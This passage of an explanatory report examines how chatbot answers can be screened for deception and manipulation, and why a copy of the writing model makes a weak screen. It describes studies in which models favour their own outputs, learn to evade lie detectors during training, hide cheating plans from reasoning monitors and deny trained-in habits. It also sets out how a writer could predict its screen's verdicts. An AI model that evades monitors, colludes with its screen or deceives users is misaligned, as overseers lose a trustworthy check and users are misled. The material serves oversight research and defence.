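The successor is much cheaper because the probe checks everything and passes only about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues ran it on real traffic for a month without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. They compare four designs:

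| Design | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Queries refused |
|---|---:|---:|
| Older system, with separate checks on questions and answers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers, the cheaper one first | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is a share of the older system's computing, not the model's. If that older system also added 23.7% to the model's computing, the newest one adds about 0.8%.

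The fall in refusals is smaller than it first looks. Cunningham and colleagues contrast 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, but the first is a share of queries and the second a share of conversations, which may contain several queries. In their table, the older system refused 0.073%, and two of the designs refused less than the final one. But the final design was the hardest to defeat. People trying to break it found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older system.

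A probe needs the model's activations, so only whoever runs the model can use one. In one example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while a small separate model needs about 8 billion. A messaging app has only the text, so it would have to run a separate model on everything it checked.

These figures may not apply to persuasion. Few people ask about weapons, so the probe can quickly clear nearly all traffic, whereas people constantly ask chatbots for advice and recommendations. If a probe for persuasion had to forward half of all traffic instead of 5.5%, screening would take about nine times as much computing, or 7% to 8% of what the model itself uses, which a company could probably afford.

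Accuracy is a bigger problem. A low refusal rate depends partly on the threshold developers choose. In most of their tests, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold so that a classifier flagged 0.1% of a public collection of conversations. Developers could set a persuasion classifier's threshold the same way, but the classifier might then miss most of the deception. Experts can largely agree on whether a text gives usable help with a weapon, while people labelling misleading statements often disagree.

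The user's role also differs between screening for weapons help and screening for persuasion. Someone seeking help with a weapon is the attacker, and cutting off the answer keeps the rest from them. A user who receives a misleading answer is the person the screen is meant to protect, and they have already read the first part by the time the screen cuts it off.

### Holding or rewriting the answer

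If the screen holds an answer until it is complete, it can check for omissions. But if the model takes ten seconds to write the answer, the user has to wait ten seconds, plus the time for the check, before starting to read. Users might accept that for a question about their savings but not for casual conversation, so a company could hold answers only on certain subjects. The delay matters much less when the model is writing an email, because nobody is watching the text appear.

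A screen that finds a fault could also rewrite the answer, for instance by adding that most similar funds gained about 20%. Joe would then get a better answer instead of a refusal. But the screen would add its own mistakes and possibly its own slant, and Joe could not tell which words came from the model and which from the screen. Showing the missing figure in a separate note, much as Tarsney proposes for his browser plugin, would avoid that problem.

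### Whether users notice manipulation on their own

Screening would matter less if users could easily recognise manipulation themselves. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested this with 2,012 regular readers of e-books. Each chose a book to receive, using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers had picked one book in five at random to be "sponsored", and in some groups they told the chatbot to promote those books.

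| How participants chose | Picked a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming promoted books |
|---|---:|---:|
| Search, with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, with sponsored books listed first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The last column gives the share of the books participants named as promoted that were in fact sponsored. Participants who noticed no promotion count as zero. When the chatbot tried to persuade participants without a label, only 22.3% noticed any steering, but those who did were usually right about which books it favoured.

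The chatbot that hid its aim sold fewer sponsored books than the one that did not, but still nearly twice as many as the search page. Similarly, phishers weaken a message when they remove its urgent wording.

Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, got very different results from interviews with 34 people. Each person compared 11 pairs of chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral, and said whether anything felt manipulative. Favouritism towards a brand was obvious to 31 people, but only 19 noticed padding that prolonged the conversation, and 17 noticed excessive flattery. Some accepted flattery as ordinary politeness.

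Nearly everyone in the interviews noticed the favoured brand, while fewer than a quarter of the book buyers noticed the chatbot's steering. The interviewees saw a neutral reply beside the manipulative one and were asked a question that invited suspicion. Their example was also cruder, since the chatbot listed products when asked about the best colour of light for sleep, whereas the book buyers had asked for recommendations. In ordinary use, Joe gets only one answer and has no reason to doubt it. Software working for him could provide a comparison by sending the same question to a model without the broker's instructions.

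### Labels and notices

The "Sponsored" labels in the book experiment lowered the share of sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The labels did not clearly fail, because the researchers had chosen the sponsored books at random. Those books were no worse on average than the others, so a reader who saw the label could reasonably pick one anyway.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* tests two notices in an experiment where 1,500 UK adults each discussed a policy issue with a chatbot that argued for a set position. Without a notice, the chatbot moved opinions by an average of 12.6 points out of 100. With a prominent label identifying it as AI, the shift was 13.1 points. When the notice also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its goal, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

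The AI label gave people almost no new information, because at least 98% of participants in every group recognised that they were talking to an AI chatbot, even without the label. They did not know the chatbot's instructions, but only someone who has those instructions can write a notice disclosing them. The broker could supply a false version, so somebody would have to check it.

Smith and colleagues tested more detailed notices with DISARM, their interface for exposing a chatbot's tactics. The 488 participants, all in the United States, chose a subject they were unsure about and rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Everyone talked to the same kind of chatbot, which secretly steered them towards a harmful goal, such as taking high risks with their money. Of the participants, 250 used an ordinary chat window and 238 used DISARM.

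After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM interrupted with a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. It then labeled each manipulative reply as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Participants could open a reply to see the relevant phrase highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the hidden goal it might serve. An earlier version kept a detailed panel open beside the conversation, but the 12 people who tried it rarely used the panel, so the researchers replaced it with a summary that users could open.

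Participants without DISARM moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal, and those with it moved 3.3 points. The researchers report this 12-point difference as a 78% reduction, and it equals about half a standard deviation. Few users became confrontational. They went along with the conversation in 40.5% of their messages and challenged the chatbot's motives in 4.6%.

DISARM's notices were nearly always right because they drew on the chatbot's own plan for each reply, so the result shows what accurate notices can do. The researchers' text-only classifier was hardly better than chance at agreeing with human labellers (a kappa below 0.11). Notices based on it would often have named the wrong tactic or flagged a reply that used none.

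Every chatbot in the experiment was manipulative, so the experiment can't be used to estimate the harm from false notices. Wachowiak and colleagues did test their warden with honest assistants, and it worsened the decisions of people using them. Smith and colleagues also tested all of DISARM's features together, so the first general warning may have caused much of the effect. If it did, the accuracy of the later marks matters less, but the warning would probably turn people against an honest chatbot too.

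A model company could provide notices like DISARM's more easily than anyone else, because it has the model's instructions and could make the model plan its replies openly. But a broker who hid the goal would be unlikely to want the company to display it.

### Reviewing conversations afterwards

A company can also review conversations after they end, when it has the whole exchange and time for slower checks, and it can compare thousands of them. One answer that leaves out how similar funds performed may be an oversight, but if the broker's assistant leaves this out every time, the omission is probably deliberate or a fault in the model. The company can then correct the model or close the broker's account.

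A correction helps people less when it comes after they have been misled. After the book experiment, Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored and let participants choose again between keeping their book and taking a dollar. Between 30% and 39% had initially kept the book, depending on the group. In the groups where the chatbot tried to persuade, that share fell by only about five points. Many participants may still have liked the book, and a dollar is a small stake.

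Smith and colleagues found a similar effect when they told all participants at the end about the chatbot's hidden goal. Those who had used an ordinary chat window then thought less of its advice, but still rated it more favourably than those who had seen DISARM's notices during the conversation.

### Scam warnings on phones

Phones already filter messages for the recipient. According to Google's *Android Security*, the company's Messages app moves known spam to a separate folder based on the sender's reputation and the message's content. A model on the phone checks messages from unknown senders for signs of more complicated scams. Simons (2026) reports in *Your Android phone is getting these 4 new anti-scam features* that Google would add an optional mode in October 2026 that also analyses messages in the cloud.

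Gemini's new mode for detecting scam messages on Android is meant to judge the sender's intent. InternetUA's *Gemini тепер розпізнаватиме шахрайські повідомлення на Android* (2026) describes Google's example, in which a stranger pretends to send the recipient a photo of the recipient's dog. When the recipient says the number is wrong, the stranger keeps chatting and asks for the recipient's name. Nobody has mentioned money yet, so a filter that judged each message separately would find little wrong. Google says the messages remain encrypted on their way to a protected system that its own staff cannot access.

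Android gives its warnings at several moments. One appears in the notification, before the user opens the message. Ubergizmo's *Your Pixel Phone Can Warn You About Likely Chat Scams* (2026) describes another that appears in the keyboard while the user is writing a reply. Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* describes alerts during a call when the caller's speech resembles a known type of fraud. In 2025, Android Authority reported on a test with UK banks in which the phone warns users who share their screen with an unknown caller while a banking app is open, and lets them end the call with one tap.

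The banking warning responds to a dangerous action, whatever the caller says, and comes just before the harm. Joe's phone could likewise warn him when he is about to buy the Alder fund, even hours after the conversation. This would not help with a misleading conversation about immigration, because he may change his opinion without taking any action that could trigger a warning.

Android takes its strongest action when it can check the caller's identity. TechRepublic's *Google Launches New Android Security Features to Fight Scams, Theft* (2026) describes a feature that ends fake bank calls before the scammer can talk. InternetUA reports that in Brazil, where Google works with banks on the feature, the phone hangs up if a caller fails verification. By Google's count, Android blocked more than three million such calls between June and October. Like DMARC, this check depends on who is making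 contact. When Android analyzes only the words, it usually warns the user and lets them decide.

It is hard to tell how often the warnings are wrong. In an October 2025 information sheet, Google claims to protect against billions of dangerous messages and calls a month, and notes for one feature that "Accuracy varies". Google limits false alarms by applying several of these checks only to people outside the user's contacts. A similar rule would exempt an assistant that Joe had chosen and used every day.

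### What the EU's ban requires

The European Union's AI Act has banned some forms of manipulation since 2 February 2025. In guidelines adopted that month, the European Commission lists four conditions, all of which must hold:

- Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
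- The result causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* notes that the guidelines are not binding. In the Commission's interpretation, the ban can apply even if no human intended the manipulation, but it does not cover lawful persuasion. Misleading information can count as a deceptive technique, so the answer about the Alder fund might meet the second condition. But it might not meet the fourth if Joe lost only a few percentage points of return.

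The ban does not specifically require companies to screen outputs, but the Commission expects them to take proportionate measures against foreseeable manipulation. Its examples include safe design, technical safeguards, limits on use and more user control. An output screen could be one of these measures. Monitoring for misuse must not become general monitoring of the businesses that use the system.

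The ban also covers open-source systems, even though their developers cannot screen the output of copies that other people run. A separate rule, in force since 2 August 2026, requires companies to ensure that users know they are talking to an AI system. In the UK experiment, labelling the chatbot as AI did not make it less persuasive.

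## What fails when the writer and the screen are the same model

A company that offers an assistant can screen its answers with a second copy of the same model. The copy is easy to set up and can interpret the text as well as the model that wrote it. But the two copies share all their training, unlike Acme's gateway and the attacker who writes to Joe Barnes, which have nothing in common. How much this matters depends on where the deception comes from.

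### Whose intention it is

When the broker's assistant misleads Joe about the Alder fund, the intent comes from the broker. A copy of the model that receives only the answer and the figures for similar funds has no instruction to help the broker, so it may judge the answer fairly. Wachowiak and colleagues' warden had roughly this role, and it more than halved the adversary's success rate even though both came from the same model family.

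Suppose nobody has told the assistant to favour anything, but during training users gave higher ratings to cheerful answers about investments they already liked, and the model learned to leave out discouraging comparisons. A copy used as the screen may have the same tendency and rate the misleading answer as helpful, without any plan to conceal anything.

Two cases lie in between: a sibling model from the same developer, and another developer's model trained on similar data. *Preference Leakage* (2025) gives some idea of how a judge's bias changes with the distance between models. In its experiments, one model generated training text, a "student" model learned from that text, and a judge rated the student. A higher score means that the judge favoured the student more:

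| Relation between the judge and the model that generated the text | Bias score |
|---|---:|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The generator had itself learned from the judge's text | 19.3% |
| Same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The bias is much smaller between sibling models. But training on another model's text produced more bias than being its sibling, so models with different names can still be closely related if a developer trained one on the other's output. Sibling bias also varies. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tests judges that handle images as well as text, found a preference for the sibling model in nine of the 12 pairings between different Qwen-based models.

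### Self-preference

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own text more favourably than other judges do. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 compare summaries of news articles. Each model tended to prefer its own summary to another model's, so they could not all have been judging by quality alone. GPT-4 also identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own text, self-preference increased as recognition improved. This suggests, but does not prove, that models prefer their own text partly because they recognise it.

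Later work shows that a model's preference for its own answers is partly justified, because a strong model often does write the better answer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) uses tasks with objectively better and worse answers. Harmful self-preference appeared mainly when the judge had got the task wrong itself. Stronger models made fewer such mistakes but showed more bias when they did. Long reasoning before the verdict reduced the bias.

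*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) adds that a judge may choose its own wrong answer only because the question is hard. The paper compares how often a judge chooses its own wrong answer with how often it chooses a similarly wrong one from an equally capable model. Only the excess counts as self-preference. Even when difficulty is the cause, choosing its own wrong answers is a problem for a judge used as a screen, because a screen has to catch the answers that the writer got wrong.

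Hiding the author's name does not stop a judge from favouring its own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges ranked it, even though the judges did not know who had written what. When the researchers revealed the names, the bias fell by about 8%.

By contrast, the judges in *CAREBench* (2026), a test of whether models' replies are safe for children, showed no strong tendency to pass more replies from their own model family. They decided whether each reply failed a standard, while the medical judges ranked answers against one another. A screen for deception would also apply a standard to one answer at a time, so it might show as little bias. But its standard would have to be about as clear, and people often disagree about which statements are misleading.

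### Whether models overlook their own persuasion

The Persuaficial benchmark allows a more direct test, because the four models that rewrote its persuasive passages also acted as detectors. The table shows their F1 scores on English news passages that a model had made subtler:

| Writer | GPT-4.1 Mini as detector | Llama 3.3 as detector | Gemma 3 as detector | Gemini 2.0 Flash as detector |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
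| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

Each detector judged the same non-persuasive texts in every row, so the differences within a column come only from how much persuasion the detector caught. GPT-4.1 Mini caught little of its own subtle persuasion, but it also caught little of the other models'. A fair comparison has to account for how well the detector performs overall and how hard the writer's texts are for every detector.

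The average of all 16 scores is 0.540. GPT-4.1 Mini's average as a detector is 0.137 lower, and the average score on its texts is 0.017 lower. Subtracting both differences gives a predicted score of 0.386 on its own texts, and its actual score was 0.384. In all 12 such comparisons, covering four models and three English sources, the actual score was within 0.02 of the prediction, and the average difference was less than 0.001.

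These models therefore had no particular difficulty detecting their own persuasive writing. This result supports using a copy of the model as a screen when a person tells the model to persuade, because the models wrote persuasively only when Modzelewski and colleagues instructed them to. It provides little evidence about a tendency that the model acquired in training. The detectors also received each passage in a new conversation, with no indication of its source.

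### Judging in the same conversation

A company could save computing power by asking the assistant, in the same conversation, whether its last answer was misleading. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) show why this is a poor idea in *Self-Attribution Bias*. They had ten models rate code and other actions, sometimes in a new conversation where a user presented the action, and sometimes in the conversation where it appeared as the model's own output.

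Models tended to rate the same action as safer and more correct in the conversation where they had taken it than in a new one. In one setting, they were five times more likely to approve code with a security flaw caused by a prompt injection. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation and at 0 in the original one. More reasoning did not consistently help. Just telling a model that it had written the code made little difference.

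Ordinary tests can miss this bias because they often use examples written by people or other models, for which the bias was usually much weaker or absent. A company could therefore measure a low error rate in testing and get a much higher one in use. Presenting the answer to the copy in a new conversation largely avoids the problem, but the copy has to process the text again.

### Shared errors

A copy that shows no favouritism can still fail because it has the same misconceptions as the writer. Suppose the writer checks its own draft, the screen checks it again, and each misses a share e of misleading answers. If their misses are independent, both miss e² of them. If the misses have a correlation of c, both miss

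e² + c·e(1 − e).

Suppose each check misses 10% of misleading answers (e). Both checks miss 1% of misleading answers if the correlation between their misses (c) is 0, and 6.4% if it is 0.6. If c is 1, as it would be for two copies that have the same instructions and always reach the same verdict, both miss 10%, and the second check catches nothing the first one missed.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, derive a general version of this formula and test it on 15 open-weight models. They counted how often two models accepted the same false claim. When they used one kind of probe to read each model's verdict from its activations, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 across families.

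If each check misses 10%, changing families would by this measure reduce the shared misses from 4.2% to 3.3%, while halving both error rates and keeping the correlation at 0.36 would reduce them to 2.0%. The measured reduction from changing families was about as small, from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims, and with another kind of probe the rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Choosing a more accurate screen therefore matters more than choosing one from a different family.

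*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports the same kind of correlation, at 0.46 on one set of questions and 0.38 on a harder one. Adding more models also helps less than these figures imply. On the harder set, the models in the pool were all wrong on the same 3.0% of questions, while a standard calculation from the pairwise correlation predicted 0.5%. According to the paper, this simple version of the calculation exaggerates the gap.

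Some better-known figures are easily mistaken for c. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models were both wrong on a multiple-choice question, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choices would have matched a third of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Both figures count only cases where the models failed together, so they do not measure how often that happens.

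*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measures forecasting errors instead. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The correlation reflects the size and direction of errors, so it does not fit the formula either, but it is good evidence that models from three developers can make similar errors.

Shared errors can also make a judge look biased, because a judge that would have given the same wrong answer has no reason to mark it wrong. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had judge models mark answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked as right 71% of the answers from a smaller model in its family and 67% of those from Llama 3.1-70B, although the smaller model had scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and Llama had scored 51%.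 Judges generally gave higher marks to models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy.

Kim et al. and Goel et al. both found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Better models could therefore improve screening less than their accuracy suggests. If the miss rate e fell from 10% to 5% while the correlation c rose from 0.3 to 0.6, the shared misses would fall only from 3.7% to 3.1%.

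### A writer that can predict its screen

An outside sender has to test messages against a filter. A writer with the same judgement as its screen could instead check its drafts privately and send only one it predicted would pass, so the company would never see the drafts it rejected.

To get misleading drafts past the screen reliably, the writer would have to predict its verdicts very accurately. Suppose the screen passes 2% of misleading drafts, and the writer predicts its verdict correctly 90% of the time and sends only the drafts it expects to pass. Of 1,000 drafts, the writer would send 18 of the 20 that would pass and 98 of the 980 that would fail, so only about 16% of the drafts it sent would get through. With 99% accuracy, the figure rises to 67%. The low base rate limits the writer here, just as it causes many false alarms for filters, but a writer that is a copy of the screen might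 come close to the accuracy it needs.

The evidence that a writer and a screen cooperate when they are the same model is indirect. Panickssery and colleagues showed that a model can learn to recognise its own text with over 90% accuracy after 500 training examples. A copy used as the screen could use that ability to let the writer's text through, but recognising a text is different from predicting a verdict on it. Khullar and colleagues note that monitors' leniency towards their own actions resembles collusion, although the models tested were very unlikely to be scheming. Lenient verdicts alone therefore do not prove cooperation.

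A person with bad intentions could also use the assistant to predict the screen's verdict. The broker could instruct it to write ten versions of its answer and send the one that a careful reader would be least likely to call misleading. The assistant would then be using its own judgement to estimate the screen's. Keeping the screen's instructions secret would make this harder. Litvak's email tests showed that a model's verdicts can depend heavily on its instructions, so a copy that can't see or guess the screen's instructions may predict its verdicts badly.

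### Training that rewards passing the screen

A developer may also use a screen's verdicts to decide which answers to reward in training. The model can then get more reward by becoming honest, or by deceiving in ways the screen misses. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tested which of these happens.

Each of their 65,000 examples contained a truthful reply and a deceptive one that contradicted information in the conversation. They trained a lie detector on the activations from 5% of the examples and used it to label the rest. A truthful reply scored 1 point and a detected lie scored −1. An undetected lie scored 2, because they assumed ordinary raters would prefer it to the truth.

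If the detector catches a share d of lies, an average lie earns

2(1 − d) − d = 2 − 3d.

Lying earns more on average than telling the truth only if d, the share of lies the detector catches, is below one third. A detector that catches half of all lies should therefore make honesty the better strategy, as long as the model lies at random. But a model that finds a kind of lie the detector misses earns 2 points each time it tells one.

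That helps explain why the training method mattered. GRPO has the model generate its own replies and learn from their scores, so it can explore. Some models trained this way evaded the detector and deceived in over 85% of replies. DPO, which trains the model on a fixed set of replies, kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates. GRPO also produced honest models when the detector caught enough lies, or when a strong enough penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour.

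The experiments mostly used a small model, and the lies were plain contradictions, so the misleading answer about the Alder fund would not have counted as a lie. A screen for that kind of deception would probably miss more, leaving the model more ways to get past it. The detector also read the activations of the original model, which training had not changed. If a company used each newly trained model as its own screen, training could change the screen along with the writer.

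### What a model company can see and a gateway cannot

A model company can examine the writer's activations for signs of deception, which gives it a large advantage over Acme, which has no access to an attacker's thoughts. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that a linear probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies with a false-positive rate of 1%. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) identified a mistake in the code that set the probe's threshold, and correcting it reduced the detection rate to 73.2%.

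They then tested lie detectors in two situations. In one, they told models to lie about trivia questions the models could answer correctly. In the other, they trained models to have a hidden habit and deny it. One such model assumed the user was a woman and chose feminine forms when translating into French, but when asked directly, it denied having any information about the user's gender. The researchers used the models' written reasoning to check that the denials were lies.

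The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---:|---:|
| Goldowsky-Dill's probe, which reads the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe that reads the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier that uses answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

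The detectors worked well when a person told the model to lie, which is also when a copy of the model is most likely to be a fair judge. They did much worse when training had made lying part of the model's behaviour. Part of the drop comes from the threshold, and a better one could recover some accuracy, since Goldowsky-Dill's probe still had a 75% chance of scoring a randomly chosen lie higher than an honest reply on the trained models.

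A second model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained models. This score is somewhat inflated because the researchers had selected cases in which the reasoning revealed the lie.

Detectors also often fail on new types of lie, especially when the transcript alone does not reveal the lie (*Beyond Liars' Bench*, 2026). A probe may confuse lying with negation, because "The sky is green" and "The sky is not blue" can produce similar activations. None of this shows that a probe could detect a true but misleading answer.

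Probes are also no more independent than the models' written verdicts. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, two probes accepted the same false claim 9.1% of the time, compared with 13.3% for the written verdicts of the same models. The probes shared fewer errors because they made fewer overall, but their errors were at least as correlated (0.28 for the probes, 0.25 for the verdicts).

A copy of the model may also be better at checking answers than at writing them. The writer has to produce a whole answer, while the checker can concentrate on one question, such as whether the answer leaves out something a cautious investor would want to know. Khullar and colleagues' tests on code support this. In a new conversation, a model rated working code above failing code in about 99% of pairs, even though it had written both. The figure was 89% when it rated code in the same response that produced it.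 But running tests can show whether code works, and there is no such test for whether an answer is misleading.

### Testing the remedies

The table sets five possible remedies against the ways in which a screen can fail:

| Remedy | Self-preference | Shared errors | Prediction by the writer | Training to pass the screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another developer's model | Usually reduces it | Reduces them slightly | Makes it harder | Little help if its verdicts affect rewards |
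| Evidence outside the text | Avoids it where a record settles the matter | Strong help | The writer cannot change the record | Rewards claims that no record covers |
| Fact-checking | Little room for it if the checker looks facts up | Strong help with false claims | The writer can mislead with true claims | Rewards misleading with true claims |
| Human samples | Measure it | Measure them | Hard to predict | Can reveal evasion |
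| Keeping the screen out of training | No effect | No effect | Little effect | Removes the direct reward |

Using another developer's model as the screen helps most by making its verdicts harder for the writer to predict, because the two models no longer judge text identically. It does less to prevent errors that both models make. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) tests groups of models selected for how differently they produce text. Their majority votes were wrong less often than those of equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks, but the gain was usually small. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, they gave 9.0 wrong answers per 100, compared with 9.9 for the other groups.

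A screen from a different model family can be worse than a sibling of the writer if it is less accurate. Suppose the writer and its sibling each miss 10% of misleading answers, and their misses have a correlation of 0.36. They then miss the same 4.2% of misleading answers. If a model from another family misses 20% and its misses have a correlation of 0.26 with the writer's, Gorbett and colleagues' general formula gives a shared miss rate of 5.1%.

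Models from different companies are not necessarily independent either. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, with no publicly stated link between them. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) recommends measuring shared errors on the texts that a trained writer can actually produce. Two screens that often disagree on ordinary text may still miss the same deceptive answers once training has led the writer to produce them.

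Evidence outside the text is the strongest remedy where it exists. A record of what similar funds gained does not depend on what either model learned, so its errors should have little correlation with theirs. The Colombian law benchmark shows how much more such evidence could offer than consensus. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the vote could not identify which. The paper concludes that greater reliability has to come from better models or from grounding answers in sources. Even if the writer can predict that the screen will look up the fund's return, it cannot change the number. It can only switch to claims that no record can check, such as how the fund will do next year.

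Fact-checking applies this evidence to one claim at a time. The checker has to look up facts, because a model that relies on memory may approve a false claim made by its copy. Even a perfect checker would pass answers that are true but misleading, and training a model to satisfy it would reward those answers.

People can measure how often the writer and the screen fail together, which the models cannot do reliably. Kim and colleagues advise calibrating each model-judge pair against known answers. But when deception is rare, reviewers must read many randomly sampled messages to find any. In the earlier example of a chatbot that sends 100 million messages a day, about one in 99,000 of the unflagged messages was deceptive. At five minutes per message, reviewers would work about 8,250 hours for each deceptive message they found.

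One check that Gorbett and colleagues tested asks two models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. On three of the study's datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false, but these contradictions could establish an error rate of only 2% to 11%. The check could not reveal the other errors because the models' answers to those claims and their opposites were consistent.

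The second method trains a classifier to rank the claims that both models accept. Between 31% and 48% of the claims in its top-ranked tenth were false, compared with 5% to 18% of a random sample. The classifier did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of data.

A company can also plant answers it already knows are deceptive and count how many the screen catches. Those answers should come from the writer itself, or the test may miss the bias that Khullar and colleagues found.

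Keeping the screen out of training removes the direct reward for evading it. Cundy and Gleave cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed plans to cheat, and the model changed its reasoning to avoid triggering the monitor. But a company that trains ten versions of a model and releases the one its screen flags least selects for evasion as well as honesty, even though the screen never affected a reward. The company could keep a second screen, based on different evidence, for measurement only. If the first screen's flags fall over successive versions and the second's do not, the model has probably learned to evade the first.
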